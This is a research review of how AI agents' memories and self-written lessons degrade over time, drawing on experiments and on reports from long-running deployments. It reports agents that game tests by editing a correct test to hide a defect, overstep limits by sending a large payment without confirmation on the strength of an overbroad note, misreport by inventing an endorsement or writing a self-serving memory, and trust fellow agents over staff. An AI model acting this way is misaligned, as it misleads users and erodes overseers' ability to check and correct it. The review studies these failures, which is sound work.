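### Lessons that get worse as the system updates them

Many memory systems store general lessons instead of notes on one task. After each task, a language model reads the existing lessons and the new experience, then adds, merges or rewords entries, which researchers call consolidation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested whether such lessons keep improving.

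Agents' scores often rose at first and then fell as their notes and lessons were rewritten. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, scores peaked after about 20 updates and fell until the test ended at 100 updates, in some cases below the score without memory. On WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent succeeded in 64 percent of episodes with lessons from 8 examples, but in 20 percent with lessons from 128 examples, the same as with no memory.

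The best-known result comes from 19 visual puzzles in the style of the ARC-AGI benchmark, all of which GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. It then built lessons from the same puzzles, one at a time and with the correct solutions in view, and tried them again. After ten rounds it solved 10 of the 19, so it failed on a little under half. The paper's abstract gives a failure rate of 54 percent, but according to the body of the paper, that is roughly the share GPT-5.4 still solved.

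The fall from 100 to 54 overstates the damage done by the lessons, because Zhang and colleagues had selected puzzles that the model had solved, and models don't always repeat a success. In a different set of tasks, *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent without memory failed 9.7 percent of the time on tasks it had solved in most of its earlier attempts. Zhang and colleagues also ran a larger test ten times, on 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve at least half the time. Its average score was 58.5 percent without memory, 55.1 percent after one round of lessons and 38.5 percent after ten. The 20-point fall between no memory and ten rounds is a better estimate of the damage.

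Rewriting a lesson can remove the useful part. In one case, GPT-5-mini received a single puzzle, in which the solver must recolour the largest object, and rewrote its lesson 50 times. The first version mentioned "max size", but the last contained only an instruction to find the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", so a solver could no longer tell from the lesson what to measure.

In another run, ten passes over 19 puzzles of six types left only one lesson, about keeping objects inside a frame. The next puzzle only required removing one colour. With the lesson, GPT-5.4 looked for a frame, deleted everything and failed all ten checks, whereas it passed all ten without the lesson.

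### Order, grouping and rewording

The same experiences produced the best lessons when the model consolidated each type of task separately and in one pass. On household tasks in the simulator ALFWorld, scores were 17 to 38 points lower when the model updated its lessons in small batches than when it processed everything in a single pass. In the first comparison on the 19 puzzles, the model solved 18 after a single pass and 10 after one-at-a-time updates. Over ten repeats, the averages were 70 and 56 percent, so the single pass still had an advantage, but a much smaller one.

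Zhang and colleagues then restricted what each update could do. GPT-5.4 updated its lessons after every puzzle, 400 times in all, and then attempted 50 new puzzles of the same types.

| What the system may do at each update | New puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Reword, merge, add or delete lessons | 43% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50% |
| Add or delete lessons, but not reword them | 64% |
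| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70% |
| Keep the original solutions and write no lessons | 77% |
| No memory | 39% |

These figures do not support the paper's claim that rewording is the most damaging single step. Forbidding the model to reword or delete old lessons gained only 7 points, which is within the normal variation between runs, whereas also hiding the old lessons gained another 20. That suggests that old lessons distorted the new ones even when the model could not change them. But with eight puzzles per update, hiding the old lessons made results slightly worse, so the effect seems to depend on how often the system updates.

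In the bottom rows, the rewritten lessons were hardly better than no memory after 400 updates, while the solutions they came from nearly doubled the score. The comparison favours the solutions because the new puzzles were of the same six types, so a worked program for one puzzle is a good model for the next. Padding prompts to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, so prompt length does not explain the decline.

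On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini completed 90 percent of tasks with logs of earlier episodes and 58 to 79 percent with three kinds of lessons built without the correct solutions. On AppWorld, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with lessons, at 74 percent compared with 70 percent for the best selection of logs. The system had summarised each episode in the logs once and never merged it with others, so the ALFWorld result is evidence against repeated merging more than against summaries.

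Lee and colleagues' results suggest the same. Their system writes up to three lessons per past task and never edits them. Across eight sets of tasks, these lessons raised the average score from 79.5 to 87.0, while three existing methods reached 80.3 to 81.7. Adding links from each lesson to its source raised the score to 90.2. The methods differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting.

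In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) compared stored records with stored lessons over ten rounds, using three models on three benchmarks. Records did better in seven of the nine combinations, and lessons led by about a point or less in the other two. Storing both did worse than storing records alone in seven combinations. Their own method, which writes new guidance from the records for each task and then discards it, scored highest in seven. Liu's better notes also came from the record each time.

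Stronger models did not escape the decline. Zhang and colleagues let four of them manage their own memory over 400 steps:

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Measuring the fall from the best of many checkpoints exaggerates it, because any peak is partly luck. Claude Sonnet 5 also finished well above its score without memory. But GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended 10 points below their scores without memory, which the choice of peak cannot explain.

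In a web article also titled *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, Zhang offers a general explanation. The model generates each rewrite and then treats it as fact when writing the next, so the stored lessons drift towards what the model would typically generate as a good lesson. The loss of "max size" is consistent with this explanation, as are the better results when the model could not see its old lessons. Zhang and colleagues measured scores and inspected entries, but did not measure the drift itself.

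### From a harmless chore to a payment

A true lesson can also mislead, even if it has been written only once. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks, let them write a note about the user, and loaded that note in a later session with a very different task.

In one case, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to delete some benchmark results. The agent asked for confirmation, and the user replied, "Go ahead, no need to check with me." The agent then wrote a note that the user did not want to be asked for confirmation before actions. In a later session, a user asked it to apply payment settings that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified outside account. The agent applied the settings every time when it had the note, but in ten runs without the note it never applied them without checking first.

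Liang and colleagues repeated this with 100 everyday high-stakes tasks, such as cancelling a care visit. They also tested giving the agent the transcript of the earlier session instead of its note. The table shows how often each model acted without the necessary check.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 34% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 23% | 58% |
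| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Every task was designed to fall outside the original permission, so these rates do not measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

Other harmless sessions had similar effects. After a user asked for strict feedback, the rate at which Opus 4.7 falsely criticised sound arguments rose from about 1 to 60 percent. In a coding experiment, agents spent ten sessions correctly updating outdated tests, then encountered a correct test that was failing because a safeguard was broken. In 82 percent of runs with its own notes, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer caught the defect, compared with 1 percent with transcripts and 3 percent with no memory. Sonnet 4.6 did the same in 52 percent of runs with a note from only one repair session.

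### Faults in writing and faults in use

Liang and colleagues distinguish two faults. The agent may write a note that is broader than the user's instruction, or it may apply a memory to situations the memory does not cover. A transcript preserves the original context, so any harm it causes must come from how the agent uses it.

Both faults occurred. A model judged 93 percent of 599 permission notes to be broader than the instructions they were based on. For most models, notes also did more harm than transcripts, which suggests that the wording matters. But the experiment encouraged broad notes, because the prompt asked for a note about the user that would help in future sessions. Some users also said things like "you don't need to keep asking me", which a person might also take as a lasting preference.

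The evidence for faults in how models use notes and transcripts is harder to dismiss. Given only a transcript, several models acted unsafely at rates well above the baseline. When Sonnet 4.6 had to apply a batch of reviewed decisions, one of them harmful, it acted unsafely about 83 percent of the time with either a note or a transcript. Notes with a relatively narrow scope still led to unsafe actions in 79 percent of cases, compared with 86 percent for the broadest. GPT-5.6 wrote far fewer standing rules than the Claude models, but its notes also increased unsafe actions.

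Better wording may still help with other kinds of lessons. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that broad lessons harmed performance on neighbouring tasks more than specific ones did, and that narrowing the scope of harmful lessons fixed many of them.

Lee and colleagues worked backwards from 355 failures on tasks that an agent had always solved without memory. A model acting as judge traced 70 to a wrong lesson and 114 to a poor choice or use of lessons, including 41 in which the agent applied a valid lesson outside its scope. It found no link to memory in the remaining 171. Checking only whether stored lessons are true would therefore miss many of the failures that memory causes.

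### Where the three designs agree

In all three experiments, agents usually did better with the original record than with their own condensed version of it, but the condensed versions had different faults. Liu's notes mostly omitted rules that the writers had not yet worked out. The lessons that Zhang and colleagues studied lost conditions or mixed up types of task, and in many of the notes in *The Memory Trap*, a request about one chore became a rule for every occasion. Checking for false statements would do little about the missing rules, and longer notes would not do much to stop a single request from becoming a general rule.

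The findings of Liu and of Zhang and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Liu's chains kept improving, but Liu stopped after eight notes, all about one world with fixed rules. Zhang and colleagues' lessons on ScienceWorld were also still improving after eight updates, and declined only later, in a store that had to serve 15 kinds of task. Nobody has run Liu's chains for 100 lives or made one note cover several worlds.

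Greater capability did not remove the problem in any of the studies. The two strongest models in Liu's test lost little in easy worlds and more in the hardest ones, which weaker models could barely learn. The newer Claude models took fewer unsafe actions based on old permissions. But after the sessions with outdated tests, Opus 4.8 cheated on a separate coding benchmark in 74 percent of runs, up from 29 percent without memory, while Sonnet 4.6's rate rose by only 4 percentage points.

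Keeping the record has limits too. Wang and colleagues point out that it can include actions an agent took because of a bad lesson, so new lessons may repeat the old error. The record also keeps growing. The writers in Liu's study had at most eight short games to read, but Zhang and colleagues accept that an agent in long-term use can't keep rereading everything it has done.

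## Simulations of agents that reread their own stored conclusions

A memory store can accumulate errors even if the system never rewrites an entry. Suppose an agent answers a question from its stored records and saves the answer as a new record. When the question comes up again, the agent may retrieve that answer along with the older records. If the answer repeated a false record, the store now contains the error twice, and the agent can mistake the second copy for independent support of the first.

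Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, ran this loop with real language models and made-up facts. Each fact was a figure for an invented company, such as 68.91 million for Baldrix Holdings. The store started with ten records, some with the right figure and some with one digit changed. At each of 150 steps, a program drew eight records at random, the model answered a plain question about the figure, and the program added the answer to the store without removing any records. The model had no other source, and the prompt did not warn it that records might be wrong.

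### One answer at a time

Three quantities describe the loop:

- n is the number of records in the store.
- f is the false share of the store.
- γ(φ) is the probability that the model gives a false answer when a fraction φ of the retrieved records is false.

Suppose 12 of 20 records are false, so f is 60 percent. If the model answers falsely, the store has 13 false records of 21, or 61.9 percent. If it answers truthfully, the store has 12 of 21, or 57.1 percent. Averaging γ over all the draws of eight records that the program might make gives γ_eff(f), the overall chance of a false answer. The expected change in the false share is then roughly

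(γ_eff(f) − f) / n.

The false share tends to rise if the model answers falsely at a rate above f, and to fall if the rate is below f. Chen and colleagues measured γ by counting how often each model answered falsely after each kind of draw. By those counts, Ministral 8B would answer falsely about 38 percent of the time from a store with 12 false records in 20. Its next answer would therefore lower the expected false share slightly, from 60 percent to 59 percent (12.38 of 21).

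The table gives some of the measured rates. The last column covers 44 runs per model, each of which started with nine in ten records false.

| Model | False answers, 4 of 8 records false | 6 of 8 false | 7 of 8 false | 8 of 8 false | Runs that ended mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 10% | 93% | 100% | 68% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 27% | 59% | 86% | 100% | 70% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 52% | 91% | 100% | 73% |
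| Ministral 8B | 21% | 71% | 86% | 100% | 82% |
| Qwen3 8B | 54% | 88% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Most of these models rejected the false records when they were a modest majority but accepted them when they were an overwhelming one. Gemma usually followed two true records over six false ones, although it had no other source for the true figure. The reason is unclear.

These rates are enough to predict roughly how often a model's store ends up mostly false. Chen and colleagues replaced each model with a program that answered falsely at the model's measured rates. With rates taken from half of the invented facts, the program's predictions of the share of mostly false outcomes on the other half were off by an average of 7 or 8 percentage points. With rates from only three facts, they were off by 28 points.

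### Mostly true or mostly false

Of the 220 runs that started with 90 percent of their stored records false, 173 ended with at least 51 percent false, 39 with at most 31 percent, and only eight in between. The average final share of false records was 79 percent, but just 18 runs finished within ten percentage points of that, so the average does not represent a typical run.

Two runs with Gemma illustrate the split. In both, the first draw contained seven false records and one true one. In one run, the model first answered truthfully, did so in 148 of its 150 answers, and ended with a store that was 7 percent false. In the other, it first answered falsely, repeated the planted figure 146 times, and ended with a store that was 99.4 percent false, the highest share possible because the one true record present at the start could not be removed.

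Each false answer makes the next draw more likely to contain seven or eight false records, which every model nearly always copies. The split disappears without this feedback. When Chen and colleagues replaced the model with a coin that came up false 30 percent of the time whatever the records contained, about 38 percent of runs ended between 35 and 50 percent false, compared with 3 percent of the models' runs.

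Besides chance, the outcome depended on the invented fact, which differed between the two Gemma runs. Across all 220 runs, the choice of fact and its false variant accounted for 58 percent of the variation in final false share, compared with 6 percent for the choice of model. A test on a handful of facts could therefore give a very misleading picture of a model. With three facts, Gemma's store never ended mostly false, but with 44 it did 68 percent of the time.

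Even when only one record in ten was false at the start, Gemma's store ended mostly false in 10 of 20 runs. Larger models did no better when nine in ten were false at the start. Claude Sonnet 4.5's store ended mostly false in all 20 runs and GPT-4o's in 14, though both are much less capable than the models of late 2026.

Even badly contaminated stores contained correct information. In a separate test with stores that were 90 percent false, four models gave the right answer 18 percent of the time from a single draw. When each model answered from eight separate draws, at least one answer was right for 69 percent of items. Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination makes answers inconsistent without destroying information. That is correct for a store that deletes nothing, but an agent with eight conflicting answers would still need a way to tell which was right.

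### Facts the model already knows

With invented figures, the model can rely only on its store, whereas an agent often has some knowledge of its own. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 36 real places and their capitals, using another place's capital as the false answer. They also tested a simple threshold for predicting whether the false share would rise or fall.

Suppose a store holds 100 records, one of them false, and the model draws eight at random before each answer. The draw includes the false record 8 percent of the time. If the model copies a lone false record with probability g, its next answer is false with probability 0.08 × g. The false share of the store should grow if this probability is higher than the current share of 1 percent, so the threshold for g is 12.5 percent.

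The false share moved in the predicted direction in 353 of 360 runs on real capitals, all of which started with one false record in ten. This is weaker support than it seems, because each prediction used a copying rate measured in the same run and so was not a forecast. All but about 19 of the runs also ended with mostly true records, so always predicting a fall in the false share would probably have worked almost as well.

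In the paper's detailed results, when nine in ten records were false at the start, about 17 percent of runs on real capitals ended mostly false, compared with 76 percent of runs on invented facts with the same two models. The models' own knowledge explains part of the difference. When all eight retrieved records were false, the models copied them 71 percent of the time for the capitals they knew least well and 41 percent for those they knew best. But even for capitals they couldn't name without the store, they copied such records less often than they did for invented facts, where they always copied them.

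The invented facts therefore exaggerate the danger for general knowledge, but they may fairly represent the conclusions agents reach about their own work. A model could not learn from its training whether `round_price` causes a particular invoice test to fail.

### Early and late checks

Chen and colleagues also added a fixed number of verified true records during a run, as if someone had occasionally checked the answer. They added them all at the start, spread them evenly, or saved them for the end. The table shows how many of the 15 runs in each cell ended mostly false. Without verified records, seven of 15 did.

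| Verified records added | At the start | Spread evenly | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 15 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 45 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Forty-five verified records had no measurable benefit when they came at the end. The counts are small, but a much larger test, with 220 runs per schedule, produced the same order.

A verified record helps more when it is added early, partly because there are fewer false records to outweigh it. If nine of ten records are false, adding one verified record lowers the false share from 90 to 82 percent. If 159 of 160 are false, it lowers the share only from 99.4 to 98.8 percent. An early record also affects every later draw, so it can keep the agent from writing false answers that it would otherwise reread. In 12 of the first 15 runs, the rise or fall in the false share after two answers predicted how the run would end, though Chen and colleagues could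 not explain why the outcome settles so soon.

These checks only added true records and left the false ones in place, so they do not show what a late check would achieve if it also deleted the errors it found. Checking answers against the store is no substitute for checking them against an outside source. When the system saved only answers that agreed with most of the retrieved records, a majority of false records became stronger.

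### What changes with similarity search

All the results so far come from a store that draws its records at random, but most memory software retrieves the entries most similar to the query. Chen and colleagues tested retrieval by similarity with two models and ten invented facts, after adding 90 unrelated records to the store. The table shows the share of runs that ended mostly false.

| Retrieval | One false record in ten at the start | Nine false records in ten at the start |
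|---|---|---|
| Random | 53% | 93% |
| By similarity | 3% | 100% |

Similarity search made a mostly true store much safer and a mostly false one slightly worse. In a preliminary check, it returned the same eight records at every step, so the agent's new answers had little influence on what it read next. The search also did not favour the true figure. The question mentions the company but neither figure, so it gives the search almost nothing to distinguish a true record from a false one. The two other ranking methods that Chen and colleagues examined had the same weakness.

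The finding that one false record in ten can take over a store half the time should therefore not be applied to ordinary memory software. In other respects the simulation may be too optimistic, because a system that deletes or overwrites old entries could lose the last true record, and the answer could then not be recovered from the store. The simulated agent answered one question 150 times with no new evidence and no way to look anything up, which is an extreme case of relying on old conclusions.

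### Repeating retrieved work

In practice, agents rarely face the same question twice, but they do face similar ones. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents that used their past work as examples for new tasks. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned short driving routes, and one identified attacks on networked devices. All three ran on GPT-4o mini, and each retrieved between one and four of the most similar past tasks, along with the output it had produced for them.

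The agents began with 100 or 180 examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks under four rules for saving new examples. The table shows the share of tasks they completed correctly.

| What the agent saves | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Outputs that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
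| Outputs that match the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving everything gave worse results than saving nothing on two of the tasks and made no real difference on the third. The agent that saved only correct outputs did best on all three, although it stored less than half as many hospital examples as the agent that saved everything. So the poor results came from what the agents stored, not from the growth of their memory.

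Xiong and colleagues explain this by what they call experience-following, meaning that the more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. As the store grows, the agent finds closer matches and follows them more strictly, which helps if the stored work is right but spreads errors if it is wrong. The correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers. The comparison between the rules is better evidence, because the driving agent's close matches went with high success rates when the store held only correct work and much lower ones when it held everything.

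In the version published a year later, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report that some apparently correct outputs are of little use, or even misleading, as examples.

The best rule in the table requires an answer key, which a working agent does not have. In the realistic version, a language model approves each output. This nearly doubled the score on hospital records, but the driving agent did worse than if it had saved nothing.

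### Agents that grade their own work

Many systems have to use such a judge, and often the judge is the agent itself. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models approve their own mistakes. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31 percent of its wrong answers as correct. The figure was 41 percent for GPT-5.4 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4 mini. The method for establishing the right answers varied, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

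Having another model regrade the answers did not help much. GPT-5.4's grades for Haiku's answers had a correlation of only 0.29 with the truth, and its mistakes tended to coincide with Haiku's. A checker that consulted outside evidence reached a correlation of 0.76.

Asadolahi and colleagues tested how an agent's grades of its own work affect its later answers, using the 1,534 questions of BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past queries along with the grades it had given them, wrote a new query, graded it and stored it. The agent marked 76 percent of its wrong queries and 90 percent of its right ones as correct. It got 32 percent of questions wrong when none of the retrieved queries was a mistake marked as correct, and 61 percent wrong when all of them were.

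Asadolahi and colleagues use these rates to calculate how errors build up. Out of 100 questions answered with a clean memory, the agent gets 32 wrong. It marks 24 of those wrong answers as correct, along with 61 of its 68 right answers, so 24 of the 85 queries it trusts, or 28 percent, are wrong. Rereading them raises its error rate to about 43 percent, which adds more trusted mistakes, and the cycle repeats until about 45 percent of trusted queries are wrong. The observed figure was 42 percent. They conclude that the loop multiplied the contamination by about 1.6.

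Their figures do not establish that retrieving wrong memories caused the new errors. Without a memory, the same agent got 48 percent of the questions wrong. If it had graded those answers in the same way, 43 percent of the ones it marked as correct would have been wrong. The starting figure of 28 percent assumes that every question is as easy as those for which the agent happened to retrieve clean memories. Hard questions probably resemble other hard questions, so the agent is more likely to retrieve its earlier failures when it faces a question it would get wrong anyway. The link between wrong memories and new errors persisted within each of three difficulty levels, but questions within a level can still differ considerably in difficulty.

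A direct comparison by Asadolahi and colleagues gives better evidence of harm. They changed the stored grade to "wrong" whenever a query had failed to run, returned nothing useful, or filtered on a value that did not appear in the question. About nine in ten of these flags were right. With no other change to the agent, its accuracy rose from 54.0 to 56.9 percent, averaged over two orderings of the questions. With no memory, accuracy was 52.4 percent. Self-graded memory was therefore slightly better than none on this benchmark, but the agent lost more than half of the possible benefit by trusting its own mistakes.

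### Beliefs that shift with the context intact

In all of these loops, the agent sees its earlier answers without most of what led to them. But a model's conclusions can also change when it still has the whole context. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, gave them a task, and asked again with the task's text still in the context window.

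In one task, two models debated a moral dilemma or a borderline safety request for ten rounds. In other tasks, a model read up to 80,000 words by political or historical figures, or researched them on the web, and then answered survey questions on issues such as gun control. The table shows how often models switched sides.

| Model | After debate | After reading | After web research |
|---|---|---|---|
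| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

After the debates, GPT-5 also switched sides in 41 percent of the cases where only its choice of action revealed its position.

A switch is not necessarily an error, because the questions had no agreed answers and it may be reasonable for a model to change its answer after a good argument. For the safety requests, Geng and colleagues chose cases on which two models had initially disagreed, and a switch may be easier to produce in such cases.

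The changes in the models' positions in the reading test are harder to explain as responses to reasons. Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most relevant to each survey question and had the models read the rest. After reading a small set of conservative works in full, Grok 4 switched sides on 90 percent of the questions. With 10 to 200 of the most relevant sentences removed, it still switched on 83 to 90 percent. The similarity measure used to select the sentences may have missed some relevant passages, but the result suggests that the text's general slant influenced the model more than any particular argument did.

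This limits how much keeping the source can help. In Kwon's shopping problems, a model with the list of prices could redo a faulty sum because the answer depended on a few identifiable facts. If an opinion came from the overall tone of 80,000 words, there may be no single passage that would reverse it if corrected.

Web research changed opinions less than reading did. Geng and colleagues point out that research agents tend to collect short excerpts and write brief summaries, so less of the original text reaches the model. The condensed record may have protected the model from undue influence, though the two tasks also differed in other ways. Geng and colleagues measured opinions only right after each task, so it is unknown how long the changes last, or whether an agent would save its new opinion to memory and bring it into sessions where the text that prompted it is no longer available.

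## Reports from deployed and long-running systems

People who run agents for days or weeks have published accounts of false conclusions that persisted after the agent lost the context in which it reached them. These accounts show that this happens outside experiments, and the detailed ones also show how. They can't show how often it happens, because people can only report the errors they notice.

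A developer writing on slhck.info (2026) used Claude's compaction a lot at first but found it too opaque, because on returning to a session they could not easily see which assumptions had survived. They now prefer an explicit handoff document, which gives a person a chance to question an assumption before the next session starts.

Most of the detailed cases come from experiments the public can follow, and they probably overrepresent agents whose strange behaviour attracts an audience.

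### A game played from summaries of summaries

In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played the video game Pokémon Blue using software built by Joel Zhang, an independent developer. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes the setup. Every 100 turns, a summary replaced the agent's record of its recent actions, and every 1,000 turns the software compressed the existing summaries again. The agent also kept a list of current goals.

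In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the road, and the player has to buy a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard needs tea instead, an item that does not exist in Pokémon Blue. Gemini repeatedly concluded that it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for it. For a second run, Gemini was prompted to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. This seems to have prevented several similar mix-ups, though it may also have deprived the agent of some useful knowledge.

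The report uses the term "context poisoning" for false information about the game that enters the agent's goals and summary. Such errors can take a very long time to undo, and meanwhile the agent pursues impossible goals. In one example, it planned to walk in and out of a house in the hope that a guard would move. The report does not trace the tea through individual summaries, and the idea came from the model's training, so a cleaner summary might not have kept it out.

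Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini looked for hallucinations and criticised the agent's play. However, this instance read the same context as the agent, and according to the report, it was one of the causes of these fixations.

### A rejection that became an endorsement

AI Village is a public experiment that now runs 27 agents from several developers for eight hours a day. The agents share a group chat, and each has its own computer and memory file. Christine Kozobarich, an outside observer, describes the experiment in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. After 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and it condenses the file when it gets too long. Within a session, agents often catch a false memory by checking their action logs. After enough summaries, the memory file contains only the conclusion, with no record of how the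 agent reached it.

During a project to reduce global poverty, the agents built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents treated the reply as "social proof" that their tool was useful, and saved it to memory as something to mention in all future outreach. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut manual screening time by 90 percent.

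The agents would have found the error at any stage if they had checked the original email. But the claim appeared in memory as material for the next message, which gave them no reason to check. Kozobarich mentions no correction.

### What happened to corrections

*The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (Kozobarich and Horwitz) describes a longer-lived error in the same experiment. Gemini 2.5 Pro often clicked in the wrong place and recorded the result as a fault in the platform. It named these supposed faults and led the other agents in a week of debugging that "documented" 26 of them. Some Claude agents came to accept that the platform was broken and stopped attempting tasks.

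The project's director then explained that most of the problems were user error. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted this, and its memory described the named faults as "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes". But it later blamed the platform again, when it reported "game-breaking bugs" in a chess tournament and withdrew.

Gemini 3 Pro had also reported bugs, and it asked for a human volunteer to reproduce them. When the evidence pointed to operator error, it saved a note claiming that its own rigorous testing had disproved the bugs, and it left out the director. The stored conclusion was now correct, but the note misstated how the agent had reached it. The note would give a later session reason to trust the agent's own testing, although the episode had shown that this testing was unreliable.

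The agents rejected another correction. They had invented a document and spent a day searching for it. When staff told them that it did not exist, they took this as gaslighting. They treated the logs of their own searches and discussions as evidence that the document was real. Kozobarich quotes a later history of the project in which Claude Opus 4.5 praises the agents for trusting "their collective experience over official pronouncements". Any agent that reads the history will find the error presented as a reason to trust other agents over staff.

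In one case, a correction persisted in an agent's memory. In 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that a "hostile, intelligent adversary" was working against it through its computer. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* recounts that staff asked the other agents to help. Several suggested that Gemini might be mistaken and urged it not to dismantle its firewall. Gemini followed their advice, found that everything worked, and dropped the idea of an adversary, all within nine minutes. The correction was in its memory at the end of the day and was still there a week later.

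This correction may have held because Gemini had directly observed that nothing was wrong, although pressure from so many other agents could also explain it. Gemini returned to its assigned goals, but it was no better at them and went back to attributing its misclicks to bugs.

Kozobarich and Horwitz call their account "far from a rigorous or scientific document", and they chose memorable episodes. The Gemini models involved are also well behind those of late 2026, but newer models made a related mistake in August.

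### Messages an agent did not remember sending

Claude Opus 4.6 had taken out a loan on Manifold, a prediction market whose currency is mana. On August 6, 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 was passing messages between Opus 4.6 and several users of the site. One user wanted Opus 4.6 to send all its mana to the lender, and Opus 4.5 forwarded this request to a second user, aydi. When Opus 4.6 refused, Opus 4.5 told two other users how to contact Opus 4.6 directly, but it did not write to aydi again, so the forwarded request was the last message in that conversation.

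Someone also broke into Opus 4.6's Manifold account that day. Another agent, GLM-5.2, then described the requests for repayment as a coordinated pressure campaign, and this description entered the agents' memories. The next morning, Opus 4.5 reread its conversation with aydi. It did not remember sending its messages there, and they contradicted the story in its memory, so it concluded that someone had impersonated it. GLM-5.2 accepted this conclusion, and three agents drafted a public post that described the impersonation as fact.

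In *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, a viewer writing as floomf2653 reconstructed these events from the project's time-stamped recordings. The viewer also sent the agents a correction. Others can check the sequence of events against the recordings, but the explanation of why Opus 4.5 drew its conclusion is the viewer's interpretation.

The agents that inflated the Heifer claim could have corrected it by opening an email. Opus 4.5 did open the record, which consisted of its own messages, but took them to be forged because they did not match its memory.

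A second note from the same afternoon may have had a larger effect. Opus 4.6 changed a line in its memory from ignoring spam to ignoring "ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign". This put reasonable requests to repay a debt in the same category as an attack. The next day, Opus 4.6 said it would not repay the loan even if someone gave it the full amount. In floomf2653's view, Opus 4.6 probably decided against repayment when it changed the line. The agent also said that repaying would conflict with its goal of building up its balance, so the note may not have been the only reason.

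### Work taken as finished

Coding agents can reach a false conclusion even when no one has written it down. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes how the company asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a copy of claude.ai over many sessions. Late in such a project, an agent starting a new session would sometimes see that much of the existing code worked and declare the job done. In other sessions, the agent found a half-built feature with no documentation and had to guess what had been done in the previous session.

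In the first kind of failure, the code was real and the agent was right that earlier sessions had made progress, but it had no record of what remained. Anthropic responded by having the first session write a list of more than 200 features and mark every one as failing, so an agent with no evidence about a feature should now treat it as unfinished.

In a March 2026 post, Anthropic reports that agents tend to praise their own output confidently, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. In one test, Opus 4.5 worked alone on a program for making simple video games. The result looked right at first, but the game characters did not respond to the controls because the code connecting them to the game was broken. Nothing on the screen indicated that the code was broken.

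Anthropic had a separate agent check the work by clicking through the running program. In early runs, that agent found real problems, then concluded that they did not matter and approved the work. Its grades seemed reasonable only after several rounds of changes to its instructions.

Some of these faults are specific to particular models, so a case report about one model can go out of date within months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window. Compaction did not fix this, so Anthropic had to start fresh sessions from a handoff document instead. Opus 4.5 largely did not do this, and Anthropic went back to compaction.

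### Errors that only the user could correct

In another article Anthropic published in March 2026, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation about the shape of the debris from particle collisions. For each of the plan's 102 tasks, Claude read its previous summary, did the work, and wrote a new one. After three days it had a 20-page draft that looked professional.

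The central formula was wrong. Claude had carried it over from a different physical system without adapting it, and all the later calculations depended on it. The formula looked natural, so Schwartz missed the error at first and then needed hours to confirm it. Schwartz then told Claude, in a single instruction, which part was wrong and to derive it from first principles, and Claude corrected the formula and redid the later calculations.

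The summaries did not create this error, but they let later tasks build on the formula as a settled result. Claude had had no reason to doubt the formula, but it was able to repair the error because it could derive the formula again, which is the condition that Kwon's shopping experiments identified.

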